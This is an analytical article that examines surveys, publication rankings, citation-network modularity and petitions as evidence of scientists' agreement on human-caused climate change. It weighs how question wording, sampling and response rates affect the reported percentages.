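For *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues surveyed geoscience faculty again in September 2019. John Cook, who had led the 2013 review of abstracts, was a co-author, so this was not a check by outsiders. The team strengthened the claim about human activity to say that warming is happening "mostly because of human activity", and gave burning fossil fuels as an example.

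| | 2008 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,257 | 10,929 |
| Responded | 3,146 (30.7%) | 2,780 (25.4%) |
| Claim about human activity | Significant contributing factor | Main cause of warming |
| Agreement among all who answered | 82% | 91.1% |
| Agreement among meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
| Agreement among economic geologists | 47% | 84.1% |
| Agreement among specialists | 97.4% of 77 | 98.7% of 153 |

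The specialists' figure is the most useful result because it largely removes Helsdon's objection. Of 153 people whose expertise Myers and colleagues had confirmed by checking their publications, 151 accepted that humans caused most of the warming. The Wilson interval is about 95% to 99.6%, narrower than in 2008 because the group was twice as large. The definition of an expert also mattered less this time, with agreement ranging from 91% to 100% across the several definitions the researchers tried.

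The 100% agreement was among confirmed experts who had each published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019. It doesn't show that every such expert agrees. If the group had 50 members, it could plausibly have contained no dissenters even with a true agreement rate of 94%. Even if it had included all 153 confirmed experts, the result would still have been compatible with a true rate of 98%.

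The response rate was slightly lower than in 2008. If specialists responded at the overall rate, the 153 who replied came from about 600 invited, and agreement among all 600 could be anywhere from 25% to 99.7%. As before, agreement near the lower bound would require almost every missing specialist to disagree.

### How much opinion had changed

Writing for the journal's publisher, Harper (2021) presented the results as a strengthening of the consensus in *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved in 10 years?* She reported that agreement among all respondents rose about 11 points, from 80% to 91.1%. Her 80% is lower than the 82% published in 2009 but close to the 79% obtained by counting everyone who skipped the question.

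The change in wording makes that increase hard to interpret. Anyone who thinks humans caused most of the warming should also think they contributed significantly to it, so the new question should have drawn less agreement. On that reasoning, the real increase would be larger than 11 points. But the two percentages also treat missing answers differently. The 91.1% is a share of the 2,548 people who answered the question about cause and excludes another 232 respondents. Counting those 232 as not agreeing lowers it to about 83%. The comparable figure for 2008 is 79%, so agreement among respondents probably rose, perhaps by much less than Harper reported.

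The rise among meteorologists, from 64% to 91%, is even less certain. In 2008, 23 of them said yes, 4 said no and 9 were unsure. Excluding those who were unsure would have given 85%, so a difference in how the two surveys handled uncertainty could account for much of the change. With only 36 meteorologists, the 2008 figure also has a wide margin of error. For economic geologists, the rise is smaller when measured from 54.5%, the share among those who answered the question, instead of 47%.

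Some scientists may also have changed their minds, while others retired and younger colleagues replaced them. It's impossible to tell from the surveys how much each contributed, because they polled two groups of faculty rather than the same people twice.

### The same questions in other fields

In 2015, J. S. Carlton and three colleagues put the 2008 questions to scientists outside climate research. They surveyed nearly 700 scientists at the Big Ten, a group of large American universities, according to Purdue University's *Purdue study* (2015). NCSE's *Polling scientists on climate change* reports that 93.6% said temperatures had risen from pre-1800s levels, and that about 92% accepted human-caused climate change.

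Burton wanted researchers to ask people like Carlton's respondents. His page quotes a comment that polling climatologists about climatology is like polling homeopaths about homeopathy, and that scientists in neighbouring disciplines would be better judges. More than nine in ten of Carlton's respondents agreed, a smaller share than among the 2008 specialists.

Their 92% is about ten points above the 82% for earth scientists in 2008. That difference doesn't measure a change in opinion either, because Carlton kept the wording but surveyed different disciplines, while Myers and colleagues surveyed a similar population but changed the wording. To measure the change, researchers would have to ask geoscience faculty the 2008 question again. Asking a random half of them the 2019 question instead would show how much the wording matters.

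## Questionnaire surveys of climate scientists since 1991

In 1991, the polling company Gallup asked 400 members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union whether human-induced greenhouse warming was now occurring, and 66% said yes. In 2007, Stephen Farnsworth and Robert Lichter asked 489 members of the two societies the same question, and 84% said yes. This comparison avoids the main problem with comparing the 2009 and 2019 surveys of geoscientists, which is that their questions were worded differently.

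The 18-point rise is too large to be sampling error. If both samples were random, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 12 to 24 points. But the claim respondents agreed to is weak, since a scientist who attributed only a tenth of the warming to humans could have said yes. Lichter (2008), in *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers*, described the result fairly, as a belief that human activity contributes to global warming.

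Gallup's 1991 sample included 97 people doing research on global warming, and 67% of them said yes, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The survey therefore doesn't show the expertise gradient found in later surveys. But with only 97 people, the confidence interval runs from 57% to 76%, so there could have been a modest gradient in either direction.

Some of the increase must come from new members replacing old ones. Suppose the members who left were no more skeptical than those who stayed, and nobody who stayed changed their mind. Even if every newcomer said yes, newcomers would have to make up 53% of the 2007 membership to raise agreement from 66% to 84%. That much turnover is possible in 16 years, but it is more likely that some members who stayed also changed their minds. They had good reason to, because the question is about warming "now" and they had seen 16 more years of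 temperature records.

### Five surveys by Bray and von Storch

Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, who worked at a research centre in Geesthacht, Germany, have surveyed climate scientists five times. They began by interviewing 43 scientists in the United States, Canada and Germany, wrote questions based on the interviews, and tested them on other climate scientists. The first questionnaire had 74 questions and the second had 106.

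| Survey | Recruitment | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | By post in five countries, in the national languages | Over 1,200 | 546 | About 40% |
| 2003 | Online, through announcements containing a password | Unknown | 558 | Unknown |
| 2008 | E-mails to three lists of scientists | 2,059 | 375 | 18% |
| 2013 | E-mails to the 2008 lists, a climate mailing list and IPCC contributors | 4,491 | 286 | 6% |
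| 2015–16 | E-mails to updated lists | 3,879 | 651 | 17% |

Bray and von Storch (2007), in *The Perspectives of Climate Scientists on Global Climate Change*, call their 1996 sampling "less than ideal". In North America, they picked 500 names by institution and discipline from a mailing list that extended beyond climate science. The German Meteorological Society drew 450 names at random from its own list, and another 50 questionnaires went to two institutes in Hamburg. In Italy, 73 of 240 scientists replied.

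For their 2008 survey, *CliSci2008*, Bray and von Storch (2010) compiled three lists: authors from the ten most cited climate journals, authors whose papers Oreskes had read, and staff from the websites of research institutes. The response rates were 27%, 10% and 19%. They call the result a convenience sample, which they describe as "an inexpensive approximation of truth".

In 1996 and 2003, respondents rated the statement "Climate change is mostly the result of anthropogenic causes" from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Agreement is usually summarized as 40% in 1996 and 53% in 2003. In 2008, respondents rated how convinced they were that most of the recent or near-future climate change was, or would be, caused by humans, and 83.5% were on the convinced side of the scale.

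The 2013 and 2015–16 surveys kept the 2008 question. Paradigms and Demographics (2016), a blog, reports that about 97% of respondents to the 2015–16 survey were convinced that climate change was occurring, and that just over 85% "of that 97 percent" had some confidence that humans were the primary cause. Taken literally, that is about 83% of all respondents. The figure is second-hand, but it suggests that agreement hardly changed between 2008 and 2016.

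### Turning a seven-point answer into a percentage

Turning answers on a seven-point scale into a percentage requires deciding which answers count as agreement. Readers can try several cut-offs using the published distributions for 1996 and 2003.

| Answers counted as agreement | 1996 | 2003 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 5% | 9% | +4 |
| 1 and 2 | 23% | 33% | +10 |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | 53% | +13 |
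| 1 to 4 | 54% | 66% | +12 |
| 1 to 3, leaving out 4s and blanks | 48% | 65% | +17 |

The usual figures of 40% and 53% are the percentages of respondents who answered 1 to 3. Everyone else is counted as not agreeing, including people who skipped the question. An answer of 4, which Bray and von Storch interpret as ambivalence or impartiality, is like an abstract that takes no position. The 2013 team excluded such abstracts, and excluding the 4s and blanks in the same way raises the 2003 figure to 65%.

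Agreement rose at every cut-off, but a cut-off can also hide a change. Both surveys asked whether global warming was so uncertain that there was no need for immediate policy decisions. If answers 5 to 7 count as disagreement, 80% disagreed in both years, but the share who strongly disagreed (answer 7) rose from 32% to 46%. A steady percentage like the one between 2008 and 2016 could therefore hide people becoming more certain of a view they already held.

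The 2015–16 result also depends on how confident respondents must be to count towards it. Paradigms and Demographics reports that 14% of those who expressed confidence in a human cause were only modestly sure. Excluding them would lower the result by about 12 percentage points.

Bray and von Storch prefer to show the whole distribution. In their 2008 report, they draw a box around the middle half of the answers to each question. The box's position shows what scientists think, and a short box means that they agree. Between 1996 and 2003, the average scientist moved towards agreeing with the statement about human causes, but the answers remained about as spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.80 in 1996 and 1.84 in 2003. By 2008 the standard deviation had fallen to 1.43, though the question was different.

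### Who answered in 2003

Critics objected most to the 2003 survey. Bray and von Storch had announced it in the bulletin of the American Meteorological Society, on a climate mailing list and through institutes in Germany and Denmark. The survey required a password, but the announcement included it, and anybody could pass it on. Critics said the announcement had reached a mailing list for climate skeptics, and that a skeptic could have answered several times. The blogger Tim Lambert called the survey useless.

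Bray and von Storch replied that people at the other extreme could have done the same. They also compared the 1996 and 2003 answers to the 67 questions common to both surveys, using a statistical test of whether two samples could have come from the same population. The answers to 34 of the questions showed no discernible difference.

So it did find differences on the other 33, when chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold. But the test can't show whether scientists changed their minds, because answers may differ only because different people replied, and a biased sample could hide a real change when the answers match. Bray and von Storch acknowledge that some differences were to be expected as knowledge improved.

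They also wrote that the two groups of respondents had much in common. But the share of Americans rose from 27% to 67%, and the share of Germans fell from 42% to 10%, probably in part because the 2003 questionnaire was only in English. The share of respondents who had worked in climate science for five years or less fell from 30% to 14%.

About 10% of respondents strongly disagreed with the statement about human causes in both years, so there is no sign that skeptical intruders added many extreme answers in 2003. Even if all of the strong disagreement that year came from intruders, removing it would raise agreement only from 53% to 59%. Intruders who chose milder answers would be harder to detect.

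From 2008 onwards, each invitation allowed only one completed questionnaire, which prevented repeated answers, but response rates stayed low. Bray and von Storch (2014), in *A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013*, replied that other surveys of specialists had response rates no higher, and that scientists who chose not to take part should not criticize the results. That may be a fair reply to those scientists, but it doesn't show what the 94% who didn't respond thought.

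### What "climate change" meant

The statement used in 1996 and 2003 did not specify a time period. A scientist who was thinking of ice ages could deny that climate change is mostly caused by humans and still accept that recent warming is. In 2008, when Bray and von Storch asked what the term "climate change" usually meant in daily use, 36% of respondents chose changes in climate "at any time for whatever reason".

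That finding casts less doubt on the 2008 survey than on the earlier ones, because the 2008 form defined climate change as change between 1850 and 2100, whatever the cause, and its question about human causes specified recent or near future change. Respondents who use the term broadly in conversation could still have answered as intended.

Other answers from 1996 suggest that many of those who rejected the statement did expect humans to warm the planet. While 40% agreed that climate change was mostly human-caused, 74% agreed that global warming would definitely occur at some time in the future without a change in human behaviour. In 2003 the figures were 53% and 78%. Some respondents may have been thinking of the distant past when they rejected the first statement. Others may have thought the human effect was coming but was not yet the main one.

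This also casts doubt on the jump from 53% in 2003 to 83.5% in 2008. The 2008 question included change that "will be" caused by humans, which scientists had already been much more willing to accept. Someone who held the same opinion in both years could have counted as disagreeing in 2003 and agreeing in 2008.

### The case for many graded questions

Gavin (2008), in *A new survey of scientists*, a RealClimate post, considered it reasonable to ask what climate scientists think, but complained that Bray and von Storch had trouble deciding who was qualified to respond. Gavin and Eric (2010), in *What do climate scientists think?*, wrote that all such studies are difficult because agreeing with the consensus might mean accepting every word of an IPCC report, only the basic science, or a particular policy, and many scientists' opinions don't fit neatly into one category.

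That is a good argument for asking many questions. Bray and von Storch wanted to know how scientists judged the parts of their own field, and Bray has argued that agreement that the climate is changing should be measured separately from agreement about the cause. The 2008 averages show why this is useful (7 is the most convinced or most favourable answer):

| Question in 2008 | Average answer |
|---|---|
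| Is climate change occurring now? | 6.4 |
| Is most of it caused by humans? | 5.7 |
| Does it pose a very serious threat to humanity? | 5.6 |
| How well do global models reproduce observed temperatures? | 4.9 |
| How well do atmospheric models deal with clouds? | 2.7 |

The low rating for clouds is consistent with the high rating for human causes, because a scientist can think that models handle clouds badly and still be convinced by other evidence or by what the models do well. A yes-or-no poll would also have missed that scientists who disagree with the IPCC do so in both directions. Bray found one group who thought the panel overestimated climate change and a newer group who thought it underestimated some aspects.

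Because the surveys ask so many questions, people can pick the answers that suit them. In May 2014, Joseph Bast of the Heartland Institute and Roy Spencer cited the surveys in a *Wall Street Journal* article that called the 97% consensus a myth. Bray (2014) objected in *Misrepresentation of Bray and von Storch survey*. Accounts of the 2015–16 survey also differed. *Survey Shows Strength of Climate Science* (ClimateDenierRoundup, 2016) presented it as good news for the field, while Paradigms and Demographics stressed that "just 65 percent" had some confidence in the accuracy of climate models.

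### Three reasons a percentage can rise

In 2005, between the second and third of these surveys, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 433 US climate scientists who had published in journals featuring climate research whether scientists could say "with great certainty that human activities are accelerating global warming". The results, published in 2010, showed that 88.5% agreed. This was 35 points higher than the 53% Bray and von Storch had found two years earlier, probably because the two surveys asked different people about different claims. Humans can accelerate warming without causing most of it.

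Surveys can show growing agreement because scientists changed their minds, because different scientists answered, or because the question changed. Some repeated surveys separate these causes better than others.

| Surveys compared | Agreement | Question | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup 1991, Farnsworth and Lichter 2007 | 66% to 84% | Same | Members of the same two societies |
| Bray and von Storch, 1996 and 2003 | 40% to 53% | Same in English, but translated for many in 1996 | Mostly European, then two-thirds American |
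| Bray and von Storch, 2003 and 2008 | 53% to 83.5% | Different | Readers of an announcement, then people on e-mail lists |
| Bray and von Storch, 2008 and 2015–16 | 83.5% to about 83% | Same | People on similar but longer lists |

The first comparison is the best evidence that agreement grew. In the second, the change in nationalities could explain the whole 13-point increase only if Americans were about 33 points more likely to agree than everyone else, and neither group had changed its mind. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase. The third comparison provides very little evidence about whether scientists changed their minds, because both the question and the respondents changed.

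In the abstract of their article on all five surveys, posted on the blog Klimazwiebel (2017), von Storch and Bray describe the results as "snapshots" of five groups of scientists and report a strong increase in agreement that the warming is real. In the early surveys, agreement that global warming was certainly under way rose from 62% in 1996 to 81% in 2003. This was a larger increase than for the statement about human causes, although the change in respondents affects both.

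A panel study, which would ask the same random sample of climate scientists the same question every few years, would separate the three explanations. Suppose 1,000 people answer twice, and 150 move from disagreement to agreement while 50 move the other way. Agreement rises by 10 percentage points, and neither new respondents nor new wording can be the cause. Surveys of two separate samples could show the same rise without revealing that 200 people had changed their minds.

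The researchers would also need to recruit newcomers to the field in each round. Comparing them with the original members would show how much of the trend came from one generation replacing another. Dropouts would be a problem, especially if skeptics were more likely to leave, but the researchers could check for this using the dropouts' earlier answers.

No one appears to have surveyed the same panel of climate scientists repeatedly. Bray and von Storch wrote that they never intended to. Some people probably answered more than one of their surveys, since the 2013 invitations went to the 2008 list among others, but the published results don't track individuals' answers across surveys.

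A 2013 survey asked scientists whether they had become more or less confident since 2007 in the IPCC's "very likely" conclusion about the cause of recent warming. *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (Bray and von Storch, 2016) similarly asked how the level of uncertainty in climate science had changed since 1996. Such questions address change directly, but the answers rely on scientists remembering what they used to think.

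## Publication and citation records as evidence of agreement

Two other methods use publication records, so they don't depend on who replies to a survey or how raters read abstracts. One ranks scientists by how much they have published and how often others cite them, then checks which side the leading ones have taken in public. The other traces which papers cite which to see whether a field has split into camps.

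### The ranking of 1,372 researchers

*Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) sorted 1,372 climate researchers into two groups. The "convinced" had contributed to the physical science part of the IPCC's 2007 report or signed one of four statements on climate policy. The "unconvinced" had signed statements or petitions skeptical of human-caused warming. The team counted each researcher's climate papers in Google Scholar and excluded those with fewer than 20, which left 908 researchers.

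The consensus claim was the IPCC's 2007 conclusion that human greenhouse gases caused "most of the unequivocal warming" in the second half of the 20th century, in the wording that PRI, an investor network, quotes from the study. Anderegg and colleagues inferred researchers' views from what they had signed or helped to write, without asking them about this claim. In a later reply to critics on RealClimate, Anderegg and colleagues described the convinced researchers as accepting a weaker claim, that "much of the warming" was due "in large part" to human emissions.

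The best-known result, that 97–98% accepted the IPCC's conclusion, applies to the most active researchers, not to the full 1,372 or the 908. According to Scientific American, the 20-paper rule removed roughly 80% of the unconvinced researchers and left 93, so the original list must have included about 465 of them. These figures are enough to calculate the level of agreement at each stage.

| Group | Researchers | Unconvinced | Convinced share |
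|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the lists | 1,372 | about 465 | about 66% |
| At least 20 climate papers | 908 | 93 | 90% |
| The 200 with the most climate papers | 200 | 5 | 97.5% |
| The 50 with the most climate papers | 50 | 1 | 98% |

Agreement rises steeply with expertise here, but the 66% does not estimate what climate researchers in general think, because it depends on how many people each petition's organizers reached. The figures at the bottom of the table are less arbitrary, but they are based on very few people. The one unconvinced researcher in the top 50 appears to be a man who complained that the team had misclassified him because of a statement he signed in 1992. Anderegg and colleagues replied that reclassifying him would strengthen their result, since it would leave no unconvinced researchers in the top 50.

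The unconvinced had also published less. Skeptical Science reports that they averaged about half as many climate papers as the convinced. Scientific American gives averages of 89 papers for the unconvinced and 408 for the convinced, or less than a quarter as many. These can't be the same averages, and Scientific American's figures may include papers on all subjects.

To compare citations, the team took each scientist's four most-cited papers. Discover's *'Doubters' of Climate Change Lack Scientific Expertise* reports that other researchers had cited the convinced group's papers about 64% more often than the doubters'. The four papers could be on any subject, so a geologist who doubted human-caused warming got full credit for widely cited work on rocks. The 64% difference therefore measures general scientific prominence. It is weak evidence of how many scientists agree, or of how much those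 who disagree know about the climate.

### IPCC authors and people who signed nothing

Some critics objected to grouping IPCC authors with people who had signed policy statements, because the IPCC's reports are neutral on policy. The grouping also assumes that everyone who worked on the report accepted its main conclusion, and a specialist who contributed a few pages on sea ice might not have. Anderegg and colleagues admitted that this was an assumption, but argued that anyone who rejected the report's most basic findings would probably have stepped down. When they checked the 619 contributors against the petitions, they found 117 who had signed a statement on the convinced side and one who had signed a skeptical one.

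Those numbers are lopsided enough to make the assumption plausible, but about 500 contributors signed nothing. A second problem is that the IPCC evaluates the expertise of the people it recruits, while skeptical petitions often accept anyone who wants to sign. IPCC authors would therefore be likely to have longer publication lists regardless of what the two sides believed. The team's best answer to both problems was to repeat the analysis without IPCC authorship, using only people who had signed statements. They say the results were similar, but their reply doesn't give the figures.

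The study leaves out scientists who neither worked on the report nor signed a public statement, much as the 2013 team excluded abstracts that took no position. Anderegg and colleagues pointed out that some employers forbid staff to sign such statements and that "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". To show that the missing scientists probably held similar views, they cited two surveys, including the one from 2009, whose respondents they wrongly described as members of the American Geophysical Union. The surveys do support that conclusion, but the ranking adds no evidence about the missing scientists' views.

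Other critics found the two groups too crude for such a complicated subject. The team replied that only three of the 1,372 had ended up in both, and two of those had signed a statement they didn't support. About 35% of the signers in each group had signed more than one statement on the same side. These figures are good evidence that the signers held consistent views, but they don't show whether there are many scientists in between, since people with mixed views have less reason to sign anything.

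Another suggestion was to count only researchers who study attribution. Anderegg and colleagues answered that this would shrink the convinced list considerably and the unconvinced list almost to zero. They also thought the restriction was too narrow, because much of the case for human-caused warming comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which was understood long before the first attribution studies. Their first answer is more important, because Tol had a similar worry about the 2013 abstracts, most of which came from people who study impacts or mitigation. If the unconvinced group had included many attribution researchers, the restriction would have lowered agreement.

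### Cliques, suppression and the blacklist charge

In Mongabay's *Scientific expertise lacking among ‘doubters’ of climate change* (2010), Anderegg anticipated the objection that the convinced scientists were a clique who cited one another, and he questioned whether "group think" could drive the patterns.

If each camp cited only its own papers, as the objection holds, the average paper in the larger camp would gain no citations from the camp's size, because the additional citations would be spread over additional papers. A famous paper would gain many, though, since almost everyone in the camp might cite it. Among the 908 scientists, the convinced outnumbered the unconvinced by about nine to one, and the team compared only each scientist's most famous papers, so camp size could account for some or all of the 64%. It doesn't affect the 97–98%, because the team ranked researchers by papers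 published, not by citations.

Another objection to publication counts is that journals had suppressed dissenters' work. Anderegg and colleagues called this "a totally unsupported assertion". Many journals publish on the climate, and Google Scholar includes some that welcome skeptical papers. They also cited a separate analysis by Anderegg of the scientists' training, which journals can't influence. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate or one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate scientists. Nearly half of the rest of the sample specialized in geology.

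The difference in doctorates explains, without assuming suppression, why many of the unconvinced had published little on climate. But the 20-paper rule had already removed most of those people. Comparing doctorates can't show whether the 93 who remained would have published more if referees had treated them differently.

The angriest critics called the study a blacklist. Anderegg and colleagues replied that they had only compiled lists that scientists had joined voluntarily. Their paper named nobody, and they had refused to give names to journalists. They posted links to the original statements so that anyone could rebuild the groups. The charge concerns how the study might be used, not whether its percentages are right. Withholding the names did make the classification harder to check, much as the 2013 team's promise of anonymity to its raters did.

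### The 2019 comparison of contrarians and scientists

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians, who included politicians and business people, were speakers at Heartland Institute conferences, lead authors of a report by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC, a group set up to challenge the IPCC), and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The scientists were the most-cited authors found in a search of about 200,000 research articles.

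Only 224 of the contrarians had an article in that set, so the team limited some comparisons to those 224 and the 224 most-cited scientists.

| Measure | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Research articles (224 in each group) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations of those articles (224 in each group) | 130,833 | 992,206 |
| Media articles, all sources (386 in each group) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream sources (386 in each group) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
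| Media articles, all sources (224 in each group) | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream sources (224 in each group) | 1,619 | 2,235 |

In the paper's main result, contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles than scientists did. That advantage came largely from people who had published no climate research, and from blogs and minor outlets. Among the 224 published contrarians, it shrinks to about 5% (the paper reports 1%, but its counts work out to 5%), and in mainstream sources the scientists were ahead by 38%.

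The sevenfold gap in citations shows much less than it seems to, because the team chose highly cited scientists to compare with the contrarians. Any group of ordinary climate scientists would also have had far fewer citations than those scientists. In January 2020, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling conceded in *Addendum* that demonstrating a difference in scientific authority or media visibility would be "tautological" given how they had selected the groups. They said they had aimed to compare the two kinds of prominence side by side.

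The addendum also specified that Heartland and the NIPCC supplied 226 of the names on the contrarian list. DeSmog supplied the other 160, who were involved with contrarian organizations "to varying degrees". The team had counted how often the media mentioned each person, without checking whether the mention was favourable. Eight people had qualified for both groups. Some were included by mistake because they shared a surname with a prolific climate scientist, and a few were highly cited researchers who had associated with contrarian views. The team kept all eight among the contrarians and reported that its main findings did not change.

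The team chose the 386 scientists by citations, without regard to their opinions, and at most eight (2.1%) were also on a broad list of contrarians. This overlap is the only part of the study that bears on agreement. Petersen and colleagues noted that it was consistent with surveys of scientists, and it is close to the 2.5% that Anderegg and colleagues found among their top 200. But a scientist can doubt the IPCC's conclusion without speaking at a Heartland conference, so the overlap is better evidence of how rare prominent public dissent is than of what scientists privately think.

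### Modularity and a six-paper example

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed measuring agreement by the shape of a field's citation network, in which each paper is a point and each citation a link, to avoid having to judge individual scientists or papers. Because scientists mostly cite papers they agree with, as The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* explains, Shwed and Bearman expected a divided field to form separate clusters.

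The measure of how far a network splits into clusters is called modularity. It is the share of links that fall inside the clusters, minus the share one would expect there if the links were random but every paper kept the same number of them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), which used modularity to identify the topics that scientists work on, has the standard formula:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

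Here $m$ is the number of links in the network. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if papers $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they aren't, and $k_i$ is the number of links that paper $i$ has. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the number of links expected between the two papers by chance. The last factor, $\delta(c_i, c_j)$, is 1 if both papers are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a cluster count. An algorithm chooses the clusters by searching for the grouping that makes $Q$ as large as possible.

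Adding up the terms one cluster at a time gives a version that is easier to work out by hand:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

$L_c$ is the number of links inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the total number of links its papers have, with each internal link counted twice because it belongs to two papers.

Take six papers, A to F. Papers A, B and C all have links to one another, and so do D, E and F. A single link joins C to D. That makes seven links, three inside each cluster and one between them, and $d_c$ is 7 for both clusters. So

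$$Q = 2\times\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36$$

Adding links between the clusters lowers the result:

| Links between the two clusters | Total links | Highest Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 1 (C–D) | 7 | 0.36 |
| 3 (C–D, B–E and A–F) | 9 | 0.17 |
| 9 (every paper linked to every other) | 15 | 0 |

In the last row, the best grouping puts all six papers in one cluster, and there is no division left to measure.

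Citations run in one direction, from newer papers to older ones, and *On the Stability of Community Detection Algorithms on Longitudinal Citation Data* (2009) warns that methods developed for social networks may not suit citation networks. The choice of algorithm also affects the measured modularity. Lecture slides from SOCI 424, a university sociology course, show modularities of 0.37 and 0.46 from two algorithms applied to the same small network, the characters of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. A trend over time is therefore more informative than any single value, provided that the researchers use the same algorithm throughout.

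### Climate, smoking and vaccines

Shwed and Bearman tried the method on claims that scientists now regard as facts, such as that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. According to the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the divisions within a network became less important to its overall structure as consensus formed. They then applied the method to questions still disputed in public, including whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

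Shwed and Bearman also mapped the research on climate change. According to an article carried by both Skeptical Science and The Conversation, the network showed that researchers had settled the main question of human causation by the early 1990s and then moved on to narrower questions, such as how clouds behave in a changing climate. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) calls this pattern a spiral, because recent answers quickly generate new questions.

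Shwed and Bearman describe research on smoking in the 1950s as cyclical, with scientists returning repeatedly to the same questions. They describe research on vaccines and autism as flat, with scientists continuing to respond to outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman considered irrelevant. The contrast suggests that public controversy doesn't necessarily mean researchers are divided, and that two fields facing organized campaigns of doubt can develop differently.

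The early date for the climate consensus is hard to reconcile with the surveys. In 1991, only two-thirds of the scientists Gallup surveyed said that human-caused warming was under way, and in 1996 only 40% of Bray and von Storch's respondents agreed that climate change was mostly caused by humans. The scientists who wrote the most influential papers may have agreed earlier than the rest, and the wording of the 1996 question probably lowered the 40% figure. Scientists may also have been citing the same papers by the early 1990s without yet agreeing on what those papers showed.

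### Whether a network can be united without agreement

In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated citations as positive links and the lack of a citation as disagreement. Some citations are negative, since a scientist who wants to refute a paper has to cite it. In the six-paper example, adding three citations between the two clusters lowers $Q$ from 0.50 to 0.17, whether or not those citations are attacks.

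Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for. They also called it self-defeating to separate positive from negative citations, because this would require the expert judgement that the method was meant to avoid. That is a reason to leave the citations unsorted, but it doesn't show that negative ones are too rare to matter. As a compromise, people could read a random sample of the citations between clusters. If nearly all of them were favourable, the critics' objection would be much weaker, and the main analysis could stay automatic.

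Modularity can also be high when nobody disagrees. If a network consists of $k$ clusters of equal size with no links between them, its modularity is $Q = 1 - 1/k$. Two opposing camps would score 0.50, while ten specialties that ignored one another would score 0.90. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, as the research communities became more separate. It dropped sharply in the late 1990s, just after the journals began labelling articles by discipline, a change that is unlikely to have resolved a scientific dispute.

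It helps to have evidence from outside the network. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* found that modularity in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. It interpreted this as the field consolidating, and noted that a handbook and an influential textbook appeared at about the same time.

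Citations may also disappear once everyone accepts a result. *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science* recounts that Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied how scientists work, observed that a finding can become so familiar that nobody cites a source for it. Physicists don't cite Newton when they use his law of motion. The remaining citations are then mostly about open questions, so the citation network of a settled field could look more divided than its members are on the main claim.

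Some researchers look at shared references instead of direct citations. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* calls shared references "perhaps the most direct expression of scholarly consensus", because authors who cite the same literature have a common background. But opponents can have a common background too, and some evidence suggests that they do in climate science.

*Clouding Climate Science* (Light, Theis and colleagues, 2022) compared 270 lead authors from the IPCC's 2007 report with 57 contributors to NIPCC reports, using 7,354 articles they published between 1970 and 2008. The two groups rarely published together. The largest connected group of co-authors contained 173 people, only one of them from the NIPCC. Most NIPCC contributors hadn't published with each other either, and 48 of the 57 had no co-author in the study, compared with 80 of the 270 IPCC authors.

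Modularity detects camps, so it would probably miss dissenters as scattered as these. Light and colleagues also measured how many references each scientist's papers shared with those of the others in the study. After adjustment for other differences, the NIPCC contributors shared somewhat fewer, but the gap was not statistically significant. With only 57 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, many of the NIPCC contributors seem to have drawn on much the same literature as the IPCC authors whose conclusions they rejected.

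## Petitions and open statements

Anderegg and colleagues used signatures to sort researchers into two camps. A signature count can't show what percentage of scientists agree with a petition, because people have no way to register disagreement, but campaigners more often cite the count as evidence of how many scientists hold a view. Someone who hasn't signed may disagree with the text, may never have seen it, may work for an employer who forbids signing, or may refuse on principle to sign public statements.

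A petition can show that some experts hold a view, but only if readers can find out who the signers are and what they know about the subject.

### The Oregon Petition

In 1998 and 2007, Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who runs the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, circulated a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on limiting greenhouse gas emissions. According to Skeptic's *Global Warming Consensus?*, the purpose stated on the petition's website is to demonstrate that the claim of "settled science" and an overwhelming consensus is wrong. By October 2016 the petition had 31,487 signatures.

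Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* reprints the petition's full text. Signers urge the US government to reject the treaty. They also agree that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human greenhouse gas emissions are catastrophically heating the atmosphere and disrupting the climate, or will do so in the foreseeable future. In the final sentence, they credit carbon dioxide with many benefits for plants and animals.

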